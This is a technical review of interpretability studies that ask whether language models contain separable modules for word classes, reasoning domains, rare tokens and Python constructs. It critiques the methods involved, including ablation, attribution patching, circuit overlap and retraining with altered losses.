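The interaction is hard to measure because it's a remainder, and any noise in the averages ends up in it. That noise makes its estimated squared length positive even when the true interaction is zero. Houghton and colleagues therefore split each word's occurrences into two halves, estimate the parts from each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels out on average. They repeat the split 200 times to see whether the result is reliably above zero.

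To validate the method, they ran 252,000 simulations using vectors with known effects. With 24 occurrences of each word in each class and at least 768 dimensions, the method estimated a true interaction of 10% as 10.1%, and falsely detected an interaction in about 5% of the runs that had none. Increasing the variation among contexts to 50 times the variation between words and classes barely changed the estimates. The real test words occur less often, typically 15 to 19 times in each class, so their estimates are less precise.

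### Interactions that the language does not contain

Houghton and colleagues next trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 words, four classes and 400 contexts. The researchers could set how strongly the word, the class, their interaction and the context affected the next token. The networks had one hidden layer and no attention.

Some of these languages had no interaction, so a word's effect was the same in every class. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer often represented an interaction anyway. In the widest networks, this interaction was small, with a median of 0.56% of the structure associated with words and classes. But it was reliably above zero in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. Networks with a linear layer can't introduce an interaction, because a sum of separate effects remains a sum after a linear step. So a vector specific to "walk" as a verb doesn't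 prove that the model has learned a special rule for it.

Houghton and colleagues tested six real models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three from the Pythia family and three trained on the kind of text available to children. They chose 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, the word accounted for about 66% of the variation among the noun–verb averages, its class (noun or verb) for 10%, and the interaction between word and class for 25%. These shares exclude variation among contexts.

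In the input embeddings, the class effect and the interaction are close to zero because "walk" has the same embedding in both uses. Both grow in later layers. In a model that reads from left to right, the difference between the two uses can come only from the preceding text, so Houghton and colleagues checked how much of the interaction is carried over from it. They trained a linear map to predict each position's vector from the one before it, using words outside the test set. In the last layer, this map accounted for 8% to 21% of the interaction. The rest depends on how the model combines the word with its context, beyond copying the preceding token.

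They applied this control only to the interaction. The class effect, which is closer to what a noun or verb module would produce, could still come largely from neighbouring words. A useful follow-up would compare only sentences in which the noun and the verb follow the same token.

Houghton and colleagues also removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a classifier for each word to distinguish its noun and verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers were right 90% and 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For subjects and objects, the figures were 80% and 84%. So information about a word's class is partly specific to that word, and removing one shared direction doesn't erase it. Some of the classifiers' success may come from traces of the preceding words.

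### Crossing topic with written form

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to whole texts. It uses 688 short samples in which topic and written form vary separately. For example, one subtraction problem appears as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The author recorded sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B (9 billion parameters) and looked for "specialist" features that respond mostly to one combination of topic and form.

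Different forms of the same topic had few specialists in common. The number of specialists two forms shared, divided by the number found in at least one of them, averaged 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma. If each form has five specialists, sharing one gives 0.11 and sharing two gives 0.25. Across all the features together, however, texts grouped by topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.50 for texts on the same topic and 0.14 for texts on different topics in GPT-2 Small, and 0.83 and 0.70 in Gemma.

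A cluster of texts on one topic can therefore exist even if the most selective features follow written form. But shared words could also produce such a cluster, since "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight" both contain "eight" and "three". Several of the "topics", such as formal and conversational writing, are styles. The author reports "moderate" confidence both in the method and in how far the findings apply to other models.

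*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) changes the form more thoroughly. It compares the features active in Gemma-3-27B on English sentences and on their Russian paraphrases, which share neither script nor wording with the English. Some of the same features were active for both, so this model has features that follow meaning. This is compatible with the forum post because the comparison covers all active features instead of only the most selective ones, and the model is more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

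Models can also learn to treat form as a sign of topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes OLMo-2 models trained on artificial data that linked sentence templates to subject areas. When the researchers combined the templates of one area with the content of another, accuracy fell by about 0.40 to 0.60 in all but one setting. A cluster that seems to follow a topic may therefore depend on how people usually write about it.

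### General behaviour without a separate part

Even a very local rule can generalise widely. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained tiny transformers on strings in which any of 50 "M" tokens could come before any of 50 "N" tokens, and any of 50 "P" tokens before any of 50 "Q" tokens. The pairs appeared in different positions among random tokens. The models learned to predict an N after an M, even in pairs held out of training for testing. This behaviour persists when the position and the particular tokens change, but it needs only bigram statistics, which a model without attention heads can learn.

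The same experiment shows that class means can be misleading, because a model may respond differently to the centre of a cluster than to its members. The researchers gave the models the average of all the M embeddings as input. Early in training, the models predicted an N after it, as they did after real M tokens. After very long training on the same strings, the largest model gave N tokens a very low probability after the average, although it still mostly predicted them after real M tokens. As with the late collapse in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it is unclear whether this happens in language models.

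Heads that generalise may also differ from the heads that drive a model's answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, ranked the heads of four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters in two ways. The first ranking measured how consistently a head's output represented a relation, such as "opposite of", across English prompts, prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions. The second measured how much the head's output helped restore the right answer in a prompt with scrambled examples. In each model, the two top-ten lists shared at most one head. The consistent heads could still steer the models' answers, with effects that were smaller but more reliable across formats.

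A head can also be important to one task without carrying anything specific to it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) identified five such heads in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing them lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.9 nats on clock-time problems and by at most 0.5 nats on other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied this head's activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21 nats, but a control that kept the requested operation the same raised it by 1.34 nats. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

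These models are at least 17 times the size of Pythia-410M, so the numbers may not carry over, but the evidence for the smaller model has the same gap. Head (1,14) follows cues across positions and parts of speech, but it may also do this for unambiguous nouns and pass on information that the model uses for many other predictions. In that case, it would be a general head rather than part of a separable part of the model for ambiguous words.

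## Whether different categories use different components

Changing the text can show which cues a component responds to, but a module must also be separable from the rest of the model. The most direct test is to find the components that matter most for each category, count how many the categories share, and damage each set in turn. Researchers have run all or part of this test on reasoning and grammar tasks, rare tokens and Python keywords.

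### What damage in both directions can show

The most convincing result would be a double dissociation, like the one between concept and token induction heads, in which damaging one part harms only the first task and damaging another part harms only the second. A dissociation in only one direction is much weaker evidence, because one task may be harder than the other. Suppose a model uses the same 100 neurons to predict numerals and names, and needs at least 80 of them for numerals but only 40 for names. Switching off any 30 would ruin its predictions of numerals but not of names, although it has no separate part for either. Damage that ruined its predictions of names would leave fewer than 40 neurons, so it would ruin numerals too. Finding the reverse pattern as well would therefore rule out a shared pool of this kind.

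Even a double dissociation can make two parts look more separate than they are. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of the correct name and 1 to the score of the correct numeral, head B adds 1 to the name and 2 to the numeral, and the model is right whenever the total is at least 1.5. Without head A, the model gets numerals right (2) and names wrong (1), and without head B the reverse happens. Accuracy shows a perfect double dissociation, even though both heads help with both categories. Measuring the loss would reveal this, because switching off either head raises the loss on both categories.

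### Scoring more than a million neurons

The largest study of this kind is the one by Han and colleagues, whose six models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons each. Switching off every neuron separately would take far too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the neurons at once. For each task, they used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The method then works as follows:

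1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation at the last token, just before the answer.
2. Calculate the gradient for each neuron, which is how fast the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative changes as the neuron's activation changes.
3. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.
4. Add up the results over all the pairs in the task.

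In symbols, the score of neuron i is

score(i) = Σ [zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)] · gᵢ

where z is the activation and g is the gradient. A neuron with an activation of 3 for "keys", 1 for "key" and a gradient of 0.2 gets a score of 0.4 from this pair. A neuron scores zero if it responds equally to both prompts, or if its activation has no influence on the choice of verb.

The calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two activations. Suppose the model's preference for "are" rises by 2 as a neuron's activation goes from 1 to 2, then stays level. At an activation of 3, the gradient and the score are both zero, even though replacing the 3 with a 1 would lower the preference by 2. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes a basic form of the method as often inaccurate, and reduces the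 problem by calculating gradients at several points between the two prompts. Han and colleagues used a single gradient but checked the results by replacing activations.

Attribution patching can also miss components that handle a whole category of tokens. One of the arithmetic tasks pairs the prompts "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", whose answers are 101 and 102. A neuron that raised the logits of all numerals equally would not affect the choice between these answers, so its attribution score would be zero even if it were central to a numeral module. To find such a neuron, an experimenter would need pairs of prompts in which the category of the next token changes, such as "The year was" and "The city was".

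### Overlap and damage in large models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks, of which 8 tested language (such as subject-verb agreement), 20 formal reasoning, 9 physical reasoning and 9 social reasoning. For each task they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set had 1,000 neurons, these averages would correspond to about 229 and 58 shared neurons. Two sets of 1,000 drawn at random from a million neurons would share about one, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

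To test the effect of damage, they took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another. During the run, they replaced the activations of those neurons with the values they would have had on the other task's alternative prompt. The average losses of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them conceal large differences between domains, as these falls in accuracy (in percentage points) show:

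| Domain | Its neurons, its other tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The pattern for language and formal reasoning is close to a double dissociation. Difficulty is unlikely to explain it, because the models' average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in every domain. The evidence for a separate social part is weaker, because neither of its comparisons with other domains was statistically significant. The overall average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight would lower the average from 25.9 to 19.1 points. Some of the formal tasks are also near-duplicates, such as adding two numbers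 and adding three.

These figures measure more than the models' dependence on the neurons, because an activation from the alternative prompt carries evidence for the wrong answer and can push the model toward it. When Han and colleagues instead replaced the activations with their averages in Qwen2.5-32B, the fall within a domain shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 points for physical reasoning. The falls across domains were between 0.3 and 1.0 points, so the separation remained, but the dependence on these neurons looks much smaller.

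The separation is also clearest among the top-ranked neurons. When Han and colleagues enlarged the sets from 0.1% to 5% of all neurons, average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Random sets of that size would overlap by about 2.6%, so chance explains only a small part of the sharing. In Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting these larger sets reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The models may therefore combine specialised neurons with a much larger number of shared ones, rather than use a separate network for each domain.

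### When circuits share few parts but can replace each other

Hanna and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five tasks about the form of language with several about reasoning or knowledge. Instead of taking a fixed number of neurons, they looked for each task's circuit, the smallest set of top-scoring connections between heads and MLPs that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured that share by

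F = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m − m(0))

where m is the intact model's performance, m(C) is its performance when everything outside the circuit receives activations from the alternative prompt, and m(0) is its performance on the alternative prompt alone.

The median overlap between circuits was 15% for two language tasks and 11% for a language task and a reasoning or knowledge task. By this measure, the models have hardly any common language part. But the two groups were more distinct when Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to perform another. The circuit preserved a median of 11% of performance between language tasks and 14% between the other tasks, but only 1% or 5% across groups, depending on the direction.

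The two measures can disagree because overlap gives every connection the same weight. Two circuits of 100 connections that share only ten have an overlap of 10/190, or about 5%. If those ten account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit may still perform the other's task fairly well. Circuits can also overlap heavily but perform each other's tasks poorly, if the connections they share are needed for almost every task. In these models, every circuit contained all the MLPs. An experimenter who compared only lists of components could therefore miss a shared module or mistake general-purpose components for a module.

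### Shared words, and a model that fails the tasks

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Physical reasoning prompts mention objects and materials, and social reasoning prompts mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore tested whether grouping tasks by prompt similarity would give the same groups as grouping them by neuron overlap. They compared each set of clusters with the four domains, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Clustering by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Clustering the prompts by a model of sentence meaning scored 0.39, by averaged word vectors 0.36, by the words they contained 0.12, and by Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings 0.04.

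They also tested whether pairs of tasks from the same domain overlapped more after controlling for how similar their prompts were. They did under all four measures of prompt similarity, but the effect was only 0.14 standard deviations when the measure was sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others. Part of the grouping may therefore reflect what the prompts are about. The controls also left out the answers. Many arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, and neurons that help choose between numbers could create overlap without doing any arithmetic. This can't be the whole explanation, because formal reasoning also includes logic questions answered with "Yes" or "No" and code that returns words such as "apple".

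In GPT-2 small, the other control, language separated from the rest, but the kinds of reasoning did not separate from each other. The model got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% of the time on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored below that on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. Neuron overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.57 times as high without the language tasks, a borderline difference (p = 0.05). Leaving out any other domain did not weaken the pattern.

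Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the modules depend on a model's ability to do the tasks, and that the datasets alone do not create them. The comparison supports the second point better than the first, because GPT-2 differs from the large models in size, training text and instruction tuning as well as ability. Its split between language and the rest may also partly reflect the form of the prompts, since the language tasks are mostly sentences to complete, while many of the others are questions or include worked examples.

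The baseline doesn't settle the main question for small models. If a model gives the same answer whatever the prompt, attribution patching has no successful calculation to trace. GPT-2's failure at social reasoning doesn't show whether it has a component for closing quotation marks, which it can predict. A fair test would use only categories that the small model predicts well, and it would need a different cut-off. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% is 37 neurons, and two categories that share one of them overlap by 1.4%. In Pythia-14M, which has 3,072 MLP neurons, the top 0.1% would be three.

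Tasks also differ from token categories. The next token may be a numeral in an addition problem, a date or a price, and only the first requires arithmetic. A component for arithmetic should matter for sums whether the answer is "16" or "sixteen", but not for dates, while a component for numerals should matter for dates, prices and sums written in digits. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic in words and arithmetic in symbols used the same neurons in large models, which is evidence for arithmetic components. They did not test numerals outside reasoning problems, so their results provide little evidence about numeral components.

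### Influential neurons for rare tokens

Liu reached the opposite conclusion about rare tokens, which small models do have to handle. To find the 15 to 20 influential neurons, Liu replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured how much the loss changed in either direction. For common tokens, the effect declined smoothly from the most influential neuron to the least, but for rare tokens, the top neurons lay above this curve. Liu calls these plateau neurons and asks whether they form a module.

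To answer this, Liu drew a graph in which each point is a neuron and each link is the correlation between two neurons' activations over 1,000 contexts. An algorithm then divided the graph into communities with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The quality of the division is its modularity

Q = Σ [e(c) − a(c)²]

where e(c) is the share of all link strength that lies inside community c, and a(c) is the share of all link ends that belong to its members. Liu used an extension of this formula that also handles negative correlations. In Pythia-410M, the neurons that Liu classed as excitatory scored 0.05 and the inhibitory ones 0.03, against 0.04 for random neurons. In GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 0.11 and 0.07, against 0.09. None of the differences was significant.

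This is much weaker evidence against a module than it appears, because Q measures whether the plateau neurons divide into several groups. Two equal groups with no links between them give Q = 2 × (½ − ¼) = ½. But if all the plateau neurons fired in unison, they would form a single community with all the links inside it, and Q would be 1 − 1² = 0. The most obvious kind of rare-token module would therefore get the lowest score. Detecting it would require a graph that includes other neurons, so that the algorithm could separate the plateau neurons from them.

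The graphs are also very small. If a group of 20 neurons splits evenly into excitatory and inhibitory ones, each graph has ten points and at most 45 links. Liu removed all correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, which could easily discard the relevant signal. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) had measured correlations among similar neurons in Pythia-410M, which averaged 0.036 for neurons that made rare tokens more likely and 0.052 for neurons that made them less likely. These averages are slightly higher than the 0.007 for random neurons, but most links of that strength would fall below the cut-off.

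A later test in *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) gave a different result. Instead of correlation, it used mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships. The influential neurons scored between 0.27 and 0.39 in five models, and random neurons between 0.15 and 0.19. Only one of the differences was statistically significant, and Liu, Wang and Li conclude that the neurons are distributed rather than clustered. But the influential neurons scored higher in all five models, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if the models were independent. It isn't clear whether this result covers small models, because the text gives two of the sizes as 70 million and 410 million parameters, while the table gives them as 1 billion and 1.4 billion. In any case, a higher score would mean that the neurons form subgroups, which again doesn't settle whether they form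 a module together.

Liu's evidence on attention heads is better suited to the question. If a particular head sent information about rare tokens to the plateau neurons, switching it off should greatly reduce their activity. In Pythia-410M, switching off the head with the largest effect reduced it by 7.8%, hardly more than the 7.1% for a random head. Switching off all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42.1%. The attention patterns for rare and common tokens were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. These results make a single dedicated head unlikely, but Liu acknowledges that several heads could do the same job and compensate when one is switched off.

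None of this tests whether rare and common tokens depend on different components, because Liu switched off the plateau neurons one at a time and did not measure whether removing all of them would harm predictions of rare tokens and spare those of common ones. "Rare tokens" is also an unusual category, since it includes names, technical terms and fragments of words. A neuron that made the model less confident overall would shift probability from common tokens to rare ones without recognising any particular kind of token.

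### Python constructs and their keywords

Another way to look for separate components is to test whether a model has neurons for a Python construct or only for the keyword that marks it. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) examined an eight-layer OpenAI transformer trained on Python code. The model is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained such models by keeping only the largest weights after each training step. The circuits it found for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

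One of Gao and colleagues' circuits closes strings with the matching quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer responds to opening quotation marks of both kinds, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the current position. The circuit could still do the task when they replaced everything else in the model with averages, and removing the circuit severely harmed the model's performance. It looks like a component for closing quotation marks, and it also follows a skip-trigram rule. They did not report whether removing it spared other tasks, and only some of its neurons kept the same meaning in the wider training text.

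OpenAI's page for the model, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, describes it as the one used for the paper's bracket-counting results. In the circuit for this task, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text, weighting tokens nearly evenly, and a second head uses the average to determine whether a list is nested. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause errors. A circuit that seems to detect nesting can therefore depend on the proportion of bracket tokens in the text.

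Wilam studied 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list", using 50 prompts for each of 1,276 combinations of the two. (The paper describes these as every combination, but 43 × 63 is 2,709.) The "neurons" are the 2,048 outputs of each MLP, recorded at the last token of the prompt. For each kind of syntax, Wilam kept the neurons that were active in a set share of the prompts for every built-in object paired with it. For each built-in object, the neurons had to be active with every kind of syntax.

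A second set of prompts contained the keyword without the construct. For "break", these included a comment, a string and the variable name "breakdown_count". Neurons that were active for the construct but not in these control prompts are candidates for responding to the construct itself. Their share depended strongly on how active a neuron had to be before Wilam counted it. These are the results for the layer where the share was highest for single-statement syntax:

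| Type | Number tested | Low activity cut-off | High activity cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-statement syntax, such as "break" | 6 | 30.4% | 10 of 16 neurons |
| Other syntax with a keyword, such as "for" | 18 | 9.0% | 32 of 55 neurons |
| Built-in objects, such as "print" | 34 | 3.0% | 0 of 36 neurons |

Some of the model's responses to syntax therefore depend on more than the keyword's presence, while its responses to built-in objects depend almost entirely on the token. Wilam emphasises the 62.5% share for single-statement syntax, but that figure is based on only 16 neurons across six constructs, an average of fewer than three each. These totals may also count the same neuron for more than one construct.

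The method could account for part of the contrast. Wilam points out that keeping only the neurons that respond to "print" in every kind of syntax removes those that respond to its role in a particular kind. The control prompts also end differently from real code. For example, a string ends with a quotation mark, and the assignment to "breakdown_count" ends with a number. Because Wilam recorded only the last token, a neuron that responds to how a line ends could appear to respond to the construct. This might matter most for single statements such as "break", if they tend to come near the end of a prompt. Giving both sets of prompts the same last few tokens would test this.

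Nineteen kinds of syntax have no keyword, so they have no control prompts. Wilam treats their neurons as responding to the construct, but many of these constructs still have characteristic symbols, such as the equals sign in an assignment or the curly brackets in a dictionary.

Wilam did not switch off any neurons, so the results show selectivity at most. They may also be specific to sparse networks, because *CSP-Atlas* depends on most neurons being silent for any given input, which is not true of ordinary transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in sparse models have a simple explanation, but this was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

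### One network, three answers

These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies look for different things in different models.

| Study | Size of models | Parts compared | What "modular" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 24 to 123 billion parameters | MLP neurons | Tasks in one domain share neurons that other domains hardly need |
| Hanna and colleagues | 2 to 8 billion | Mainly connections between heads and MLPs | Circuits for similar tasks share parts or can replace one another |
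| Liu | 410 million and 1.5 billion | 15 to 20 MLP neurons | The neurons divide into groups that fire together |
| Wilam | Eight layers, mostly zero weights | MLP outputs | A construct is a single statement with no nested body |

Different measures can give contradictory answers even in a network with two neurons. Let a and b be independent signals with equal variance, a for numerals and b for names. The first neuron's activation is a + b, and the second's is a − b. Both neurons matter for both categories, so counting shared neurons gives an overlap of 100%. The correlation between the neurons is zero, so a graph like Liu's would have no link between them. But the sum of the two activations is 2a and the difference is 2b. The network therefore has a double dissociation between directions, though not between neurons, because removing the direction that carries the sum would erase the numeral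 signal and leave the name signal intact, and removing the other direction would do the reverse.

Saha and colleagues found signs of this arrangement in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including Pythia-410M. They trained a transformation to place sentences with the same grammar close together in one subspace, and sentences with the same meaning close together in another. They then used new sentences to test whether each subspace could find its own kind of match better than the other could. A score of 0 means that the two subspaces did equally well, and 1 means that only the intended one succeeded. When each subspace had to consist of whole neurons, the scores were 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning. When the subspaces could combine neurons freely, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.66. (The paper attributes these figures to Pythia-410M in one place and to GPT-2 XL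 in another.)

The result for grammar is more convincing than the one for meaning, because sentences with the same meaning often shared words, while those with the same grammar shared few. But finding similar sentences in a subspace doesn't show that the model uses it. Saha and colleagues removed subspaces and measured the damage only in recurrent networks, and they suggest similar tests of behaviour as a next step for language models. If Pythia-410M uses separate subspaces for grammar and meaning, removing the grammar subspace should harm predictions that depend on grammar but not those that depend on meaning, and removing the meaning subspace should do the opposite.

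## Training models so that one explanation is weakened

Ablation can mislead because the rest of the network was trained with the removed component in place. If a numeral cluster disappears when an experimenter switches off the induction heads, later layers may be failing because their input is unlike any they received in training. If the cluster remains, another component may be compensating by supplying the same information, which researchers call the Hydra effect.

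Retraining avoids much of this problem. The experimenter changes the training so that a mechanism is unlikely to form, trains a new model from random weights, and examines what forms without it. The result can differ from an ablation's. Suppose induction heads help a model learn early that digits behave alike, and the embeddings then store this information. Switching off the heads after training would leave the numeral cluster intact, but a model that never had induction heads might not form the cluster.

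### Removing the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called HAPAX. The model is trained on ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. In "the cat sat, the cat ran", the loss leaves out the second "cat" because "the cat" has occurred before, but it includes "ran".

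Two models with 1 billion parameters were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one with the ordinary loss and one with HAPAX, a loss that left out 31.7% of the tokens. On a standard test for the attention pattern of induction heads, 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model scored above 80%, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. By step 5,000, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, whose loss left out the same number of tokens at random positions, scored 93.5%, so the drop depends on which tokens the loss omits, not just on how many. Some copying returned later, but at the end of training the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's.

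Changing the loss in this way worked better than intervening on the heads directly. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads in ordinary text, the pattern faded, but the model still copied by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset any head that began to look like an induction head, a model with 160 million parameters ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual.

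Besides removing the reward for copying, HAPAX rewards the model for suppressing the token it would have copied. Only tokens that have not followed the current token earlier in the context count toward the loss. After the second "cat", the model therefore does better if it lowers the score of "sat", which had followed the first, and this requires finding the earlier "cat". Of the ten heads with the strongest induction pattern in the HAPAX model, six lowered the score of the token that copying would predict, compared with two in the ordinary model. So if repeated tokens still clustered in such a model, heads that detect repetition could still be the cause.

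Previous-token heads are also likely to remain under HAPAX, since they have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. The mixing of neighbouring tokens that explains much of the word-grid result could therefore continue.

### What remains without much copying

Şahin and colleagues gave both models 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer rather than pick it out of the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a reliable difference, and the ordinary model did better on the other 9. Across all 34 tasks, HAPAX averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers chose examples that never contained the right answer, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a reliable difference, and it averaged 22.1% to the ordinary model's 15.1%.

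The second comparison favours a model that avoids repetition. In one task, the model labels a text "positive" or "negative", and the examples can't include the right answer. If the right answer is "positive", all five examples have the label "negative", so copying a label is always wrong. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

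Tasks with many possible answers are less vulnerable to this problem. HAPAX raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.2% on past tenses and from 63.9% to 76.6% on plurals, whether or not the researchers excluded the right answer from the examples. Even on these tasks, the ordinary model may have lost points by copying an answer from an example. The results are good evidence that models can develop these abilities with much less induction, but weaker evidence that reducing induction improves them.

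A model that can turn singular nouns into plurals must distinguish the two, so the result suggests that at least some category information doesn't depend on strong induction heads. Concept induction heads, which copy meanings, also formed under HAPAX and could help group related words. But Şahin and colleagues did not test whether tokens cluster by category. Their main comparison used one random seed per condition, although two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

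### Retraining the model behind the cluster maps

The closest thing to a cluster test is an experiment in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026). Wang and Murfet retrained the 3-million-parameter model whose susceptibility map contains the spacing fin, changing how much each token counted in the loss. They based the weights on the second principal component of the original model's susceptibility vectors, which separates repeated pairs from word ends. They gave tokens at the repeated-pair end a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition, and trained four seeds per condition.

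With a weight of 0, induction heads barely formed and previous-token heads were weaker. The susceptibilities of repeated pairs were about a tenth of their usual size. Wang and Murfet found that the average susceptibilities of most other patterns changed little, but those of word parts, word ends, numerals and left delimiters changed somewhat.

This is evidence against induction as the main source of the model's response to numerals. It is weaker evidence about the numeral cluster, because averages can stay apart even when the individual vectors overlap. Testing the cluster would require measuring the distances between those vectors.

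Wang and Murfet also changed the training text. When they replaced each run of spaces with a single space, the retrained model no longer had a coherent spacing fin. In another version, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. The model trained on this text had a new fin made of delimiters, ordered by how many came before.

Long runs of a token in the training text may therefore be enough to produce a fin, without a mechanism specific to spaces. A head that averages over earlier copies of the current token could produce the same ordering for spaces and brackets. However, the map with the new fin used the altered text, while the published comparison shows the original model only on the original text. If the original model also arranged long runs of brackets by length, training on such runs would not be necessary for the fin.

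### Giving every layer its own prediction task

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, changed training for a different purpose, to make specialised heads easier to detect by ablation. The models had six layers with six heads each and were trained on grade-school texts. They split the residual stream in two. One stream kept each token's embedding unchanged through every layer, and the other started at zero and collected everything the heads and MLPs added. Each head also had a gate that could reduce its output.

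In one model, every layer had to predict the next token:

loss = loss at layer 5 + 0.1 · Σ [(ℓ + 1)/6] · loss at layer ℓ

The layers are numbered from 0 to 5, and the sum runs over layers 0 to 4. The control model had the same two streams and gates but was trained with only the last layer's loss. The comparison therefore tests the effect of per-layer supervision, not the effect of separating the streams.

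Kerce switched off pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

| Task | Test cases | Heads switched off | With per-layer supervision | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving capital letters | 8 | "Entity" heads | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | "Anchor" heads | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
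| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 50 | "Entity" heads | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

The largest ratio is the least reliable because it compares two averages whose 95% confidence intervals both include zero (−0.38 to 3.12 and −0.12 to 0.23). The result for capital letters is based on eight cases, and a chart in the same paper shows the effects as −2.7 and −0.7 instead of −11.4 and −2.1.

The choice of heads is also a problem, because the table compares heads in the same positions in the two models, and separately trained models may use different heads for the same task. In the control, switching off the entity heads lowered the probability of the right gender by 3.3 points, a larger effect than the anchor heads had in the supervised model. So the control did depend on particular heads for gender, but on a different pair. It is also unclear whether the small effects in the control come from compensation,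 because all these heads are in the last layer and only that layer's MLP comes after them.

In the supervised model, the entity heads affected capital letters much more than gender, and Kerce reports the opposite for the anchor heads. This has the form of a double dissociation, so it is the most interesting result on modules. But with only 8 and 16 test cases, a few unusual sentences could produce much of the pattern.

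### Two ways to sort the same predictions

Kerce also tested whether clusters of activation vectors reflect how a model makes its predictions. The test compared a clustering of last-layer activation vectors with one based on 163 features of the computation, such as the layer at which the prediction settled, how strongly each head attended to earlier tokens and how concentrated its attention was. The agreement between the two clusterings, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was 0.008, where 1 means identical groups and about 0 means agreement no better than chance.

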